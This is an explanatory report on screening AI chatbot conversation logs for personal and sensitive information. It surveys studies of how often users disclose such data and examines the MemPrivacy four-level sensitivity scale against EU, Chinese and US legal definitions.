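# Detecting personal and sensitive information in conversations with AI chatbots

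## What people disclose to chatbots, and why the logs are screened

Chat logs are the stored records of conversations between people and AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They hold a great deal of personal information, since people who want help with a letter, a diagnosis or a failing program usually paste in the letter, the diagnosis or the program. Screening a log means finding that information, judging how sensitive each piece of it is, and then deleting it, covering it, swapping it for a label or keeping it under tighter control. Hospitals have long done similar work on patient records before releasing them for research. Chat logs make it harder. They have no fixed fields, and a single message can mix a name, a relative's illness and a password, much as this invented one does:

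> I'm Maria Ortega. Rewrite this email to my brother Daniel: his biopsy was positive and he starts chemotherapy on Monday. Also, my script fails; the key is demo-4471. Keep sentences short.

Maria gives her full name, her brother Daniel's first name, his test result and the day his treatment starts. She also pastes in a secret key that lets a program use a service, and states a style preference. The most sensitive personal fact is about Daniel, who is not in the conversation and never agreed to share it. Someone who screened the message only for facts about the user would protect Maria's name but leave the mention of Daniel's cancer in the log.

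### The basic terms

- *Personal information* is information about a person whom somebody has identified or could identify, from that information alone or by combining it with other information. Daniel's biopsy result qualifies, because it stands next to his name and his sister's.
- A *direct identifier* points to one person by itself, as a full name, an email address or a passport number does. "Maria Ortega" is one.
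- A *quasi-identifier* is an item that many people share but that helps single someone out in combination, such as an employer, an age or a town. "Daniel" alone fits millions of men, while "Daniel, brother of Maria Ortega" fits very few.
- A *third party* is a person mentioned in a conversation who is not the user. Daniel is the third party in Maria's message.
- A *span* is the exact stretch of text that a detector marks, for instance the nine characters "demo-4471".
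- A *detector* is any rule, model or prompt that marks spans or flags conversations as containing personal or sensitive information. A rule that marks four letters, a hyphen and four digits would catch Maria's key.
- *Precision* is the share of marked items that the detector was right to mark. If it marks four spans and one is a mistake, precision is 75%.
- *Recall* is the share of the items needing a mark that the detector did mark. If it finds three out of five, recall is 60%.

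Suppose a reviewer wants five spans marked in the message: the two names, the biopsy result, the start of chemotherapy and the key. A detector that marks the names, the key and, by mistake, the word "script" has 75% precision and 60% recall. It misses both health facts, and neither score reflects that these were the worst spans to miss.

### Who screens logs, and for what

Providers have the most to screen. Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* compares the policies and interfaces of five consumer chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek). All five providers trained on consumer chats by default, though users could opt out, and kept the right to let staff or contractors read conversations for purposes such as safety, quality and support. Some reviewed chats can stay on file for up to three years after the user deletes them. Business products, which the comparison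 leaves out, typically have stronger protections. Providers also study their logs to learn what people use chatbots for, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all published such analyses. Screening determines how much of Maria's message reaches the reviewer, the analyst or the next model.

Researchers screen logs before they analyse or publish them. WildChat, a public dataset of one million conversations, came from a free chatbot service whose users agreed to share what they typed. Its curators used Presidio, a largely rule-based Microsoft tool, to find and remove personal details. The users' consent did not cover other people they mentioned. If Maria had typed her message there, Daniel's illness would have gone into a public dataset with only her consent.

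Assistants that remember their users raise the same problem. They save short notes about a person and use them in later conversations, so somebody has to decide what the notes may contain. If Maria's assistant saved "user's brother is starting chemotherapy", it would carry her brother Daniel's diagnosis into her later chats about recipes or tax. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 notes that ChatGPT had saved about 766 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model classed 41% of the notes as holding health information, most of it ages, occupations and similar details that people gave as context for health questions. The researchers searched the message before each note for requests such as "remember this", allowing for typing errors, and found none in about 95% of cases. The notes date from February 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI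 has since announced a background process that draws on many conversations at once.

Employers also have a stake, because their staff put other people's details into chats. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an early study of real ChatGPT conversations, found that users commonly disclosed information about friends, colleagues and clients when a task involved them. One user pasted an email exchange about poor living conditions and asked how to take the complaint further. Users who wanted data analysed were especially likely to disclose other people's information, and many copied whole tables into the chat.

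The harm from a missed detection depends on why the logs are screened. A provider can later delete a passport number that its detector overlooked, but a researcher who has published the dataset cannot recall the copies.

### How much people disclose

In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) made one of the first careful counts of personal information in WildChat conversations with the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models of the time. They sampled 5,000 English conversations, taking only one from each hashed IP address (a scrambled form of the user's internet address) so that a few heavy users would not dominate. They also dropped very short texts and conversations that opened with the same twenty characters as another. They ran the sample through Azure AI Language, a commercial Microsoft detector that sorts personal information into more than twenty kinds, and discarded the kinds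 with too many errors.

More than 70% of the sampled queries contained at least one identifier that the detector recognised, even after the curators had done their own round of removal. That removal often missed identifiers that were not neatly formatted. Names of people and organisations made up most of the total. Some of the detector's labels were badly wrong but still useful. None of the strings it labelled as international bank account numbers were bank account numbers, but most were access tokens for services such as Telegram, which are secrets like Maria's key. The researchers dropped the passport category because it was so unreliable, though one string in it was a real passport number.

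To see where disclosure happens, the researchers had GPT-4 sort the conversations into 21 kinds of task. They checked twenty conversations of each kind by hand, found that about 89% were sorted correctly, and excluded three kinds with accuracy below 70%. Identifiers appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests, probably because users were pasting in whole documents rather than confiding in the chatbot. People who wanted help with a message often pasted in private emails and texts word for word, especially about work and money. Much of this information was about other people. For example, one user who asked for a recommendation letter included a student's marks and courses.

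Almost 15% of the queries touched on a sensitive topic that lists of identifiers do not cover, such as sexual preferences or drug use. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk for a very small dose, and the detector flagged nothing. Fiction, in contrast, can contain many identifiers that do not belong to real people. Many WildChat users asked for stories, often erotic ones, full of names, ages and places, and Mireshghallah and colleagues concluded that it would be very hard to tell whether a given character was invented or someone the user knew.

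Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*, worked on a larger scale and used a narrower definition of private data. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot let users create a public link to a conversation, and in 2025 it emerged that search engines had indexed many of these links and web archives had kept copies. In August 2025 the researchers gathered 123,961 links, retrieved 102,627 conversations and analysed 100,342, of which 87,035 came from ChatGPT. They kept only what the users had typed, since a chatbot's reply may contain made-up addresses as examples. They then used a language model on their own machines to find private data, instructing it to ignore public figures and well-known places.

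It found privacy issues in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1%. The rate was about 7% for ChatGPT, 10% for Gemini and 37% for Copilot, though Copilot supplied only 2,571 conversations. The 9,623 separate issues fell mainly into these categories:

| Category | Issues |
|---|---|
| Location, mostly addresses | 3,485 |
| Profile: names, jobs, family, demographic details | 2,217 |
| Official and account numbers | 1,030 |
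| Contact details | 829 |
| Financial details | 447 |
| Health | 327 |
| Passwords, keys and access tokens | 250 |

The researchers rated a little under a quarter of the issues as high or critical risk. The order at the top of the table is somewhat uncertain, and location may lead it more because of how the model marks conversations than because of what users disclose. When three privacy experts read 200 of the conversations, they marked location about 12 times on average, while the model marked it 24 times, often for just the name of a city. The model marked profile details 40 times, while the experts marked them about 68 times.

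Mollaeefar and colleagues also compared short and long conversations, splitting long texts into chunks of about 15,000 characters. Of the 2,036 conversations that needed more than one chunk, 407 (20%) had privacy issues, about two and a half times the rate among the rest. The rate often passed 30% for conversations of more than six chunks, and was frequently near or above 50% for those of more than twelve. The researchers interpret this as risk that accelerates as a conversation goes on, but a constant risk per chunk would produce a similar rise. If every chunk had the same independent 8% chance of an issue, about 39% of six-chunk conversations and 63% of twelve-chunk conversations would contain one. Longer conversations give people more room to disclose, but they also give the model more chances to raise a false alarm.

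Mollaeefar and colleagues located 1,182 disclosures in the 407 long conversations with issues, and noted how far through the user's own messages each one came. The last quarter contained 60% of them, compared with 12.6%, 12.1% and 15.3% in the first three. Perhaps people relax as a conversation goes on, or perhaps they give background first and specifics when the task needs them. The researchers say they cannot separate these explanations with their data. The pattern also rests on 0.4% of the conversations they analysed, and a few very long ones could account for many of the disclosures. Even so, it is a good reason for a detector to keep scanning past the opening of a long log.

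Donated histories come closer to ordinary private use, because people typed them without expecting to share them. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 300 people in the United States and four European countries, who had obtained them under the EU's data protection law or through the equivalent option in their account settings. GPT-4o labelled each turn (one user message and its reply) and found personal data in 35% of conversations. The most common types included locations, health, and information about family and friends. More than half of the conversations about mental health contained personal data, as did more than half of those about job searches and drafting emails, the kind of request Maria made.

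People seem to give little thought to what they paste while working on a task with a chatbot. In a small experiment reported in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), eight participants who saw no privacy warning showed no sign of considering privacy and shared most of the sensitive details in their task material.

Two studies used a second set of donated chat histories, from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Zaman and Hoque found health information in about 21% of 179,057 conversations.

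Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, measured what a reader could infer from a conversation, whether or not the person had said it outright. They simulated the conversations using 240 profiles from a US national health survey. One language model played each person in a chat about feeling unwell, and a second model played the chatbot. The researchers prompted the simulated people to treat personal details as private by default and to deflect questions that felt too sensitive. A model that had not seen the profiles then read each transcript and tried to guess 21 attributes, such as age, occupation, diagnosis and history of counselling.

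Of the 240 conversations, 239 exposed at least one sensitive mental-health attribute, and 45% exposed all six that the researchers considered most sensitive. The model's first guess was right for about seven of the 21 attributes in an average conversation. Length explained only about 4% of the variation in how many attributes a conversation exposed, so a short chat about distress could reveal nearly as much as a long one.

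The figure is near-total largely because every simulated person had come to talk about their state of mind. Wang and colleagues compared their transcripts with real counselling sessions and found that both revealed about nine attributes on average, but different ones. The severity of a person's depression was revealed in 86% of the synthetic conversations and 27% of the real ones, while age was revealed in 47% of the synthetic conversations and 88% of the real ones. The researchers conclude that their method probably overstates the exposure of mental-health details and understates that of demographic ones.

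### Why the counts differ so much

| Study | Material | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | 5,000 WildChat conversations | Any recognised identifier, including names in fiction | Over 70% of queries |
| Mollaeefar and colleagues | 100,342 publicly shared conversations | Private data, leaving out public figures and places | 8% of conversations |
| Karnam and colleagues | Histories of 300 donors | Personal data as EU law defines it | 35% of conversations, 22% of turns |
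| Zaman and Garimella | 1.24 million donated messages | Any of twenty kinds of personal information | 34.5% of messages |
| Zaman and Hoque | 179,057 donated conversations | Health information, including diet and exercise | About 21% of conversations |
| Wang and colleagues | 240 synthetic conversations | A sensitive mental-health attribute that a model can infer | 239 of 240 |

Much of the spread comes from what the researchers chose to count. Maria's message would count in both of the first two rows. A request for a short story about an invented man named Daniel would count in the first, because the Azure detector marks names whoever they belong to. It should not count in the second, which aimed to find private facts about real people. What a high figure means also depends on the definition. Only 2% of the messages that Zaman and Garimella flagged contained personal identifiers, and far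 more were about work, education or habits. A screener who looked only for names and numbers would miss most of the flagged messages.

Estimates of how often people share health information with chatbots can vary widely with the definition used. Zaman and Hoque found health information in roughly one conversation in five, while Mollaeefar and colleagues recorded 327 health issues in their whole collection, about one for every 300 conversations. Zaman and Hoque's figure includes workout logs, sleep habits and an age mentioned in a question about fitness. When they counted only conversations that posed a high or extreme privacy risk, their share fell from 21% to 3.6%. That is still about ten times the rate Mollaeefar and colleagues found, and the rest of the gap must come from differences in the users and the detectors.

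Disclosure rates also depend on whether they are measured per turn, per conversation or per person, even within one dataset. Among the same participants, Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 22% of turns and 35% of conversations, and more than 90% of participants were disclosing some toward the end of the study period. A conversation counts if any of its turns contains personal data, so datasets with longer conversations will tend to show higher rates per conversation. The donated histories averaged six turns per conversation, compared with 1.7 in a later and larger version of WildChat.

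The results also depend on who the users are. WildChat required no account, and Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some people used it to keep certain requests off their own accounts, which would skew the data toward erotic stories and forbidden tasks. The people in *Chatbot Confessions* had chosen to create links to their conversations, so they probably held back the most private ones. Mollaeefar and colleagues therefore regard their 8% as a lower bound. Karnam and colleagues admitted only heavy users, with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. In Zaman and Hoque's data, about a third of conversations from Brazil carried some health-privacy risk, compared with a little under a fifth from India, Nigeria and Pakistan.

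Detectors can disagree about the same text. The clearest example is WildChat, where the Azure detector found identifiers in most of the sampled queries after Presidio had already been run on them. For *Chatbot Confessions*, the 200 conversations that the experts read give a rough estimate of the model's error. By majority vote, the experts found private data in 100 of them. The model flagged 69 of those (69% recall) and 14 of the other 100 (83% precision).

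These rates can't be used to correct the 8%, because they cannot hold for the whole collection. A model that wrongly flagged 14% of clean conversations would have flagged about 14% of the collection even if nobody had disclosed anything, and this one flagged 8%. The 200 conversations must have been harder to judge than the rest, so the true rate among the 100,342 remains unknown. A team that wants to know the rate in its own logs has to read a random sample of them.

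## Setting the levels: identifiable, highly sensitive and confidential information

Two people checking the same log will get different results unless they first agree on what counts as private and how sensitive each kind of detail is. In Maria's message, one reader might mark only the two names, while another marks the biopsy result and the key. A written scale of sensitivity levels settles these questions in advance and gives the builders of a detector a target.

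*MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out a four-level scale designed for chat, with a focus on assistants that keep long-term notes about their users on remote servers. The researchers work at the Shanghai company MemTensor, the device maker HONOR and Tongji University. In their system, a small model on the user's device finds private passages and replaces them with labels before the text leaves the device. The scale appears in three forms: a rationale in the paper, tables of decision criteria and handling rules, and a long prompt that instructs a language model which passages to extract and how to grade them. The prompt is the most detailed, with lists of contents, examples and rules for hard cases.

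### The four levels

An item counts as identifiable information (PL2) if someone could use it to identify, locate or keep track of a person, either alone or with other information they could reasonably obtain. It counts as highly sensitive information (PL3) if a leak or unlawful use would be likely to do significant harm to somebody's safety, property, health, dignity, reputation or fair opportunity. It counts as confidential information (PL4) if anyone who got hold of it could use it at once to enter an account or a system, or to take money. Everything else is PL1, which the model must leave alone.

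| Level | What the prompt places there |
|---|---|
| PL4, confidential | Passwords, PINs, security questions with their answers, one-time codes, backup codes, login tokens; payment card security codes; keys that let programs use a service, private keys, recovery phrases, database addresses that include a password; admin pages, internal network details, production settings, working details of security holes; undisclosed business information such as unpublished accounts, merger papers, internal prices and client lists |
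| PL3, highly sensitive | Numbers and images of identity documents, number plates; card numbers, accounts, transactions, pay, debts, credit scores; diagnoses, treatment, prescriptions, therapy, body measurements; precise location, itineraries, commuting routes, hotel stays; fingerprints, faces, voiceprints; the text of messages and emails, call records; ethnicity, religion, political views; information about children under 14 and their guardians; court, penalty and police records |
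| PL2, identifiable | The user's full name, exact age, date of birth, gender, phone number, email, street address, postcode, work address; usernames, profile links, IP addresses, device identifiers; employer, job title, school, class; names, contact details and relationships of relatives, friends and emergency contacts |
| PL1, low sensitivity | Preferred tone and style, tastes, habits, moods, personality, goals |

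The prompt also exempts famous people, institutions and places unless the message ties them to the user's own identity, movements or private life. For example, a question about the height of the Eiffel Tower contains nothing to mark, but "I work at the Eiffel Tower" should be marked because it gives an employer and a place of work.

The three tests concern different things, so a higher level does not always mean a worse leak. PL2 concerns who somebody is, PL3 what a leak would do to them, and PL4 how quickly someone must respond. An item can reach PL3 without identifying anyone, as a credit score does. Chen and colleagues put credentials at the top because a leaked secret must be cancelled and replaced immediately. A thief with a stolen login cookie can enter a service where the user has already signed in, sometimes bypassing a second login check. The levels are a fair guide to what needs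 attention first but a poor guide to lasting damage, since Maria can cancel her key within minutes while Daniel can never cancel his diagnosis.

Some placements look odd side by side. A street address is PL2, but the latitude and longitude of the same house are PL3. The prompt describes gender and exact age as direct identifiers. They are quasi-identifiers, but they belong at PL2 either way.

### Borderline cases

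Most of the difficulty in applying the scale is at the lower end, in deciding whether a remark about everyday life stays at PL1 or needs protection. The prompt covers several of these cases directly.

*Spending.* A payment's level depends on what the money was for. Chen and colleagues leave "Spent 86 yuan at the supermarket" unmarked, but grade 1,800 yuan for a checkup at a fertility clinic as PL3, because it reveals something about the buyer's health. A pregnancy test from the same supermarket would presumably be marked too. A 500-yuan charge to a card is also PL3 if the message gives the card's last digits. The model has to mark the whole phrase about the clinic visit, because the amount alone doesn't show why the payment is sensitive, and a log with only "1,800 yuan" covered would still mention the fertility clinic.

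*Stress and diagnosis.* Feelings stay at PL1 unless they amount to a diagnosis. "I've been under a lot of pressure lately" gets no mark, while "severe anxiety disorder" is PL3, as are records of therapy or counselling. In the prompt's worked example, a user mentions recent insomnia and a doctor's diagnosis of mild depression, and the model answer marks only the depression. Doctors also diagnose insomnia, so a careful reader could reasonably have marked both. The rule is easy to apply, but it misses conversations in which someone is plainly distressed and nobody names an illness. Wang and colleagues found in their simulated chats that a model could infer a good deal about a person's mental health from the whole conversation.

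Height, weight, blood pressure, blood sugar and similar facts count only when the user gives a value. A healthy blood pressure reading of 118 over 76 is PL3, while "my blood pressure is through the roof" is not marked, although it reveals more about the person's health. The researchers may have required a value because models find numbers more consistently than descriptions.

*Employer or job title alone.* A job title, or the name of an employer, school or class, is PL2 even when it appears alone, although "I'm a nurse" describes millions of people. Chen and colleagues' reason is that someone could collect such details and combine them. Their handling table is less strict, with a warning only for combinations such as employer, title and city. The difference affects how many messages are flagged, since many of those Zaman and Garimella flagged were about work, education or habits.

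A habit such as "I run at 6 am every morning" stays at PL1. If the user writes "I run round Mill Lane at 6 am every morning", the model must mark the place but may leave the habit, since the time does little harm without the place. A regular route to work, however, is PL3 in its own right.

The prompt also limits the model to marking the smallest fragment that carries the sensitive fact, such as only the digits in "My password is 123456". The model must not mark full sentences, because the text has to stay usable after the marked part is replaced.

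### When more than one level fits

Chen and colleagues give two rules for choosing between levels. The first is that the highest matching level applies, and nothing afterwards can lower it. For example, the prompt lists reusable session identifiers, the strings websites use to recognise visitors, under PL2 and session tokens under PL4. On many sites the same string serves as both, so it is PL4. The second rule is that a reader who can't tell which level applies should choose the higher one.

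That second rule orders the levels from PL2 up to PL4. It does not clearly cover doubt about whether an item belongs on the scale, as with the insomnia in the worked example. A team that adopts the standard should decide how to handle such cases and record its decision.

Both rules guard against leaving something serious in the log, the error that worries a privacy officer most. But they also grade many items too high. Someone who gives their height and weight to ask about a jacket size has disclosed PL3 information, the same level as Daniel's cancer, and no rule allows a reader to lower it. When many trivial items share a level with grave ones, the level no longer helps anyone decide where to look first. McCallister, Grance and Scarfone (2010), in *Guide to Protecting the Confidentiality of Personally Identifiable Information (PII)*, written for the US standards institute NIST, make this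 point by quoting the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy. He said that people who guard toothbrushes and diamonds with equal zeal "will lose fewer toothbrushes and more diamonds".

How much over-grading costs also depends on what happens to a marked item. Chen and colleagues tested three memory systems, the programs that store an assistant's notes about a user, by asking questions whose answers lay in earlier conversations. They compared the results with and without protection on two sets of conversations:

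| Protection | Fall in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Swap PL2, PL3 and PL4 items for labels, restore them in the reply | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| Swap PL3 and PL4 items only | 0.3 to 1.1 |
| Swap PL4 items only | 0 to 0.9 |
| Replace PL2, PL3 and PL4 items with asterisks for good | 8 to 42 |

The test sets held 615 and about 560 questions, so one percentage point is roughly six questions. The differences between the first three rows may be little more than noise, but the gap between them and the last row is real. Grading an item too high does little harm if a team can restore the original text, but it may ruin the usefulness of the data if the team deletes the text for good. The experiment varied which levels the system protected and did not deliberately introduce grading mistakes, so it measures only indirectly how much the tie-breaking rules reduce usefulness.

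Nobody yet knows how consistently people apply the levels. For their test data, Chen and colleagues had two language models propose labels and six annotators correct them. The annotators counted an item as right only if its marked text, level and type were all correct. The researchers report an accuracy of 98.08% after the corrections and take this as a sign that they have defined the levels well enough. But starting from a model's labels makes agreement easier, and the researchers don't report how often two people independently labelling the same unlabelled text chose the same level.

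### Maria Ortega's message, graded

The rules give these results for the message from Maria:

| Passage | Level | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Maria Ortega" | PL2 | The user's full name |
| "brother Daniel" | PL2 | A relative's name and relationship to the user |
| "biopsy was positive" | PL3 | The result of a medical test |
| "starts chemotherapy on Monday" | PL3 | Medical treatment, with its date |
| "my script fails" | None | A fact about a program |
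| "demo-4471" | PL4 | A key that works for whoever holds it |
| "Keep sentences short" | PL1 | A style preference, which the model leaves alone |

Daniel's first name alone counts as PL2, because the prompt lists relatives' names at that level without requiring a full name. His name gets a different type label from Maria's because the prompt reserves "Real Name" for the user. His biopsy result would get the same level if it were hers. Each entry in the model's output gives the text, its type and its level, but has no field for the person the information concerns.

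The key is an example of the rule on doubt. It begins with "demo", so it may well be a test key that gives no access to anything. Because a reader can't be sure, it is PL4. If that level is too high, the worst outcome is that Maria replaces a key unnecessarily.

The email is harder to label. The contents of emails are PL3, so a strict reader could mark everything after the colon up to "Monday" as communication content, including the words Maria wants rewritten. The ban on extracting full sentences suggests marking only the two medical phrases. The level of this message is the same either way. But if the email had also asked Daniel what to cook on Sunday, the strict reader would mark that question as PL3 and the other reader would leave it unmarked, and the prompt has no example that shows which is right. The same problem will come up whenever people paste in correspondence, which the studies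 of real logs found to be common.

The standard grades passages, not whole messages. A team that needs a grade for a whole message can use the highest level present, which makes Maria's message PL4. If the team removed only PL4 items, in this case the key, the message would drop to PL3 and the log would still hold Daniel's diagnosis beside both names. If it also removed PL3 items, the names would remain with nothing sensitive attached to them.

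The effect of such a cut-off on a log depends on the proportion of items at each level. Chen and colleagues tested their system on conversations they had generated and on a sample from PersonaMem-v2, a set of long conversations for testing personalised assistants. They consider the density of private details in PersonaMem-v2 closer to that of ordinary use. In that sample, about 76% of the marked items were PL2, 23% were PL3 and under 1% were PL4, so a system that protected only PL3 and PL4 would leave about three quarters of the items unprotected. In the generated conversations, PL3 made up almost half of the items and PL4 about 16%.

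### Personal data in the law

Chen and colleagues present PL2 as following mainstream legal definitions of personal data. PL2 takes its test of identifiability from those definitions, but they cover much more than PL2 does.

The main European definition of personal data comes from *General provisions*, the opening chapter of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company. Someone is identifiable if others can identify them directly or indirectly, for example by a name, an identification number, location data, an online identifier, or factors specific to their physical, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity. China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) has a similar definition. In Creemers and Webster's (2021) translation,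 *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, Article 4 defines personal information as all kinds of recorded information related to identified or identifiable natural persons, except anonymised information.

Both laws cover information "relating to" or "related to" a person who can be identified by some means, even if the information itself does not help identify them. In a log that carries Maria's name, her wish for short sentences relates to an identified person, so it is probably personal data in the EU, although it sits at PL1, the level for information that carries little risk. A company that removed every PL2, PL3 and PL4 item could still hold personal data if anything left in its records, such as an account number stored with the conversation, led back to the user.

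In the United States, McCallister and colleagues' guide for federal agencies gives a two-part definition of personally identifiable information (PII), the term those agencies use. The first part covers information that can distinguish or trace an individual's identity, such as a name, a social security number or a date and place of birth. The second covers any other information that is "linked or linkable to an individual", such as details of their health, schooling, finances or job. Distinguishing someone means identifying them, while tracing them means working out a specific aspect of their activities or status, for example from a computer's activity log. Information is linked to a person if it is stored with other information about them, or on a closely related system with no effective barrier between the two. It is linkable if somebody could make the connection using a more distant source,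 such as public records or a search engine.

McCallister and colleagues illustrate the difference with credit scores. A list of scores alone does not single out anyone, but adding ages, addresses and genders probably would. The MemPrivacy scale puts a single credit score at PL3 wherever it appears. This is safer for chat logs, because a user who gives a credit score has usually given other details nearby.

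NIST's glossary also includes a newer definition, from a 2016 circular of the US Office of Management and Budget. It defines PII as information that can distinguish or trace an individual's identity, alone or in combination with other information that is linked or linkable to a specific individual. Read literally, this definition is narrower. Daniel's biopsy result counts as PII under the older definition once it is linked to him, but under the newer one only if it helps to identify him.

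The European definition has been in dispute as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that data should not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. Member state governments rejected the change in their negotiating position, White reported in October 2026 in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Final talks could begin only once the European Parliament had settled its own position.

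### Company secrets at the top level

These definitions all concern people, but much of PL4 covers company information. The prompt puts merger papers, roadmaps, internal prices and unpublished accounts at the same level as a user's bank PIN. A roadmap relates to a company, so on its own it is not personal data under the GDPR or the PIPL. Client lists and contracts often name individuals, so they can contain both company information and personal data.

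Business secrets also fit the test for PL4 poorly. The prompt describes the core of the level as material that is "usable immediately upon acquisition", but a roadmap, for example, can't be used to log in to anything. Business secrets qualify only through a looser part of the definition, which covers key secrets whose leak could immediately cause financial loss. On that reading, PL4 groups together information that a company would be alarmed to lose, whether or not it gives access to anything.

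Screening for confidential information that isn't personal is useful because employees paste confidential documents into chatbots, and their employers will want to know. McCallister and colleagues also advise organisations to consider whether information that is not PII is sensitive in some other way, and to protect it accordingly. But a screener who reports the number of PL2, PL3 and PL4 items as the amount of personal information in a log will overstate it, because some of those items are not personal. Legal duties also differ, since people can ask for a copy of the data held about them but have no such right over a roadmap as such.

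Credentials raise a milder form of the same problem. Maria's key relates to her because it belongs to her account. If "demo-4471" were found alone in a file, it would identify nobody but would still give access to the service, assuming it is a working key.

This is easy to fix because the model also gives each item a type. Passwords, verification codes, tokens and keys have their own type labels, and there are separate labels for "Business Secret" and "Vulnerability Details". A team can keep all of these at PL4 to mark their urgency, and leave out business secrets and vulnerability details when it counts personal information.

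### PL3 and the legal lists of sensitive data

Chen and colleagues justify PL3 by appealing to the GDPR's special categories, the kinds of personal data that the regulation protects most strictly. They write that these categories explicitly include biometrics, health information, financial accounts, religious belief, sensitive identity information, location and the data of minors. However, the official list, in *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, has no entry for financial accounts, location or minors. Article 9 prohibits the use of data in the listed categories unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

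All seven items appear, in slightly different words, in Article 28 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021, official English version). The article lists biometrics, religious belief, specific identity, medical health status, financial accounts, a person's whereabouts and the personal information of minors under 14, the same age limit as in the prompt.

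| Kind of information | PL3 in the prompt | GDPR, Article 9 | PIPL, Article 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biometrics | Yes | Yes, if used to identify a person uniquely | Yes |
| Religious belief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ethnic origin, political opinions | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Financial accounts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whereabouts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Children under 14 | Yes | No | Yes |
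| Court and police records | Yes | No | Not named |
| Sex life, sexual orientation | Not named | Yes | Not named |
| Trade union membership | Not named | Yes | Not named |
| Genetic data | Not named | Yes | Not named |
| Philosophical beliefs | Not named | Yes | Not named |

PL3 resembles the Chinese law in its list of categories, and it also has the same structure and nearly the same wording. Article 28 begins with a test of harm, defining sensitive personal information as information that, "once leaked or illegally used", may easily infringe a person's dignity or endanger their safety or property. It then gives categories as examples. Article 9, by contrast, is a closed set of categories. The English versions of Article 28 differ on how serious the harm must be. The official text speaks of endangering safety or property, while Creemers and Webster write of "grave harm". PL3's "significant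 harm" falls somewhere between them.

Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, summarises examples of such harm from an official Chinese guideline. Harm to dignity includes doxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them), break-ins to internet accounts, fraud, damage to reputation, and discrimination after somebody discloses a person's religion, sexual orientation or illness. Location tracking can endanger lives, and the disclosure of financial account information can endanger property. A reader who is unsure whether something is PL3 can use these examples to consider what harm the person could suffer.

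Other parts of PL3 resemble an older Chinese standard from 2020, which had no legal force. Conventus Law's *Sensitive personal information in China* reproduces some of the standard's entries, including identity documents, the content of communications, whereabouts, precise location and accommodation. The standard may explain the prompt's unusual attention to hotel stays, though Chen and colleagues do not cite it. PL3's inclusion of court and police records is also closer to Chinese practice. According to Bird & Bird's *Guide to the GDPR*, European law handles criminal convictions under a separate provision, Article 10, and does not class them as sensitive data.

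China's newer standard, in force since November 2025, differs from the prompt on a point that matters for chat. DLA Piper's *China definition and handling of sensitive personal information helpfully clarified* (2025) explains that the standard's test of harm overrides its list of examples. A listed item may not be sensitive if leaking it would do no such harm, and harmless items may become sensitive when combined. The standard also excludes approximate location inferred from an IP address.

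The MemPrivacy prompt allows neither adjustment. Its highest-level rule keeps the height and weight of the person buying a jacket at PL3. It also grades each passage separately and forbids the model to extract anything at PL1, so it cannot detect when small facts add up to something sensitive. A user might mention a run at six every morning, a partner who works nights and a fortnight away in August. Each detail is harmless alone, but a burglar could combine them to work out when the house is empty. Chen and colleagues' handling table warns against keeping combinations of interests that could support sensitive inferences, but a model that follows the prompt passes on no PL1 details to combine.

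The gaps at the bottom of the table are more serious because they concern facts for which people suffer discrimination. The prompt's list of sensitive attributes consists of ethnicity, race or tribe, religious beliefs, and political views. It omits sexual orientation and sex life, which are both in Article 9. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *China issues guideline on sensitive personal information* also gives both among the official Chinese examples, and China's 2020 standard lists sexual orientation.

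A model might still mark such a disclosure, because the general definition of PL3 covers harm to reputation and fair opportunity, and the model may supply its own type label when none fits. But the prompt also strictly forbids extracting preferences, and a model could easily treat "I'm only attracted to men" as a preference. Chen and colleagues report no separate score for disclosures of this kind. Drug use raises a similar problem. The WildChat user who asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk gave no diagnosis or body measurement, and the closest entry in the prompt is habits, at PL1.

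Teams that use the prompt can fix most of this by adding sex life, sexual orientation, trade union membership, genetic data, philosophical beliefs and drug use to PL3 and stating that none of them counts as a preference.

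## Other ways to grade sensitivity

The PL1 to PL4 standard gives each passage one level, based mostly on the kind of information it contains. The level doesn't show whether the user gave a real value or only mentioned the subject, how private the message is as a whole, or whether the person who will read it has a legitimate reason to know the information. Researchers have developed other grading schemes to address each of these questions.

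### Separate scores for sensitivity, identifiability and exposure

For *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar and colleagues had their language model score each disclosure from 1 to 4 on three axes:

| Score | Sensitivity | Identifiability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public or harmless information | A detail that helps identify someone only in combination | A hypothetical mention |
| 2 | Limited harm, such as inconvenience | An attribute many people share, such as a job title | A reference to something specific that doesn't give it away |
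| 3 | Significant harm, for example to a reputation | An identifier within one organisation or platform, such as an employee number | The real value, where few people have access |
| 4 | Health records, financial credentials, login secrets, anything about a minor | An identifier that is unique anywhere, such as an email address | The real value, in a public conversation |

The sensitivity scores follow a method for rating the severity of harm from CNIL, the French data protection authority.

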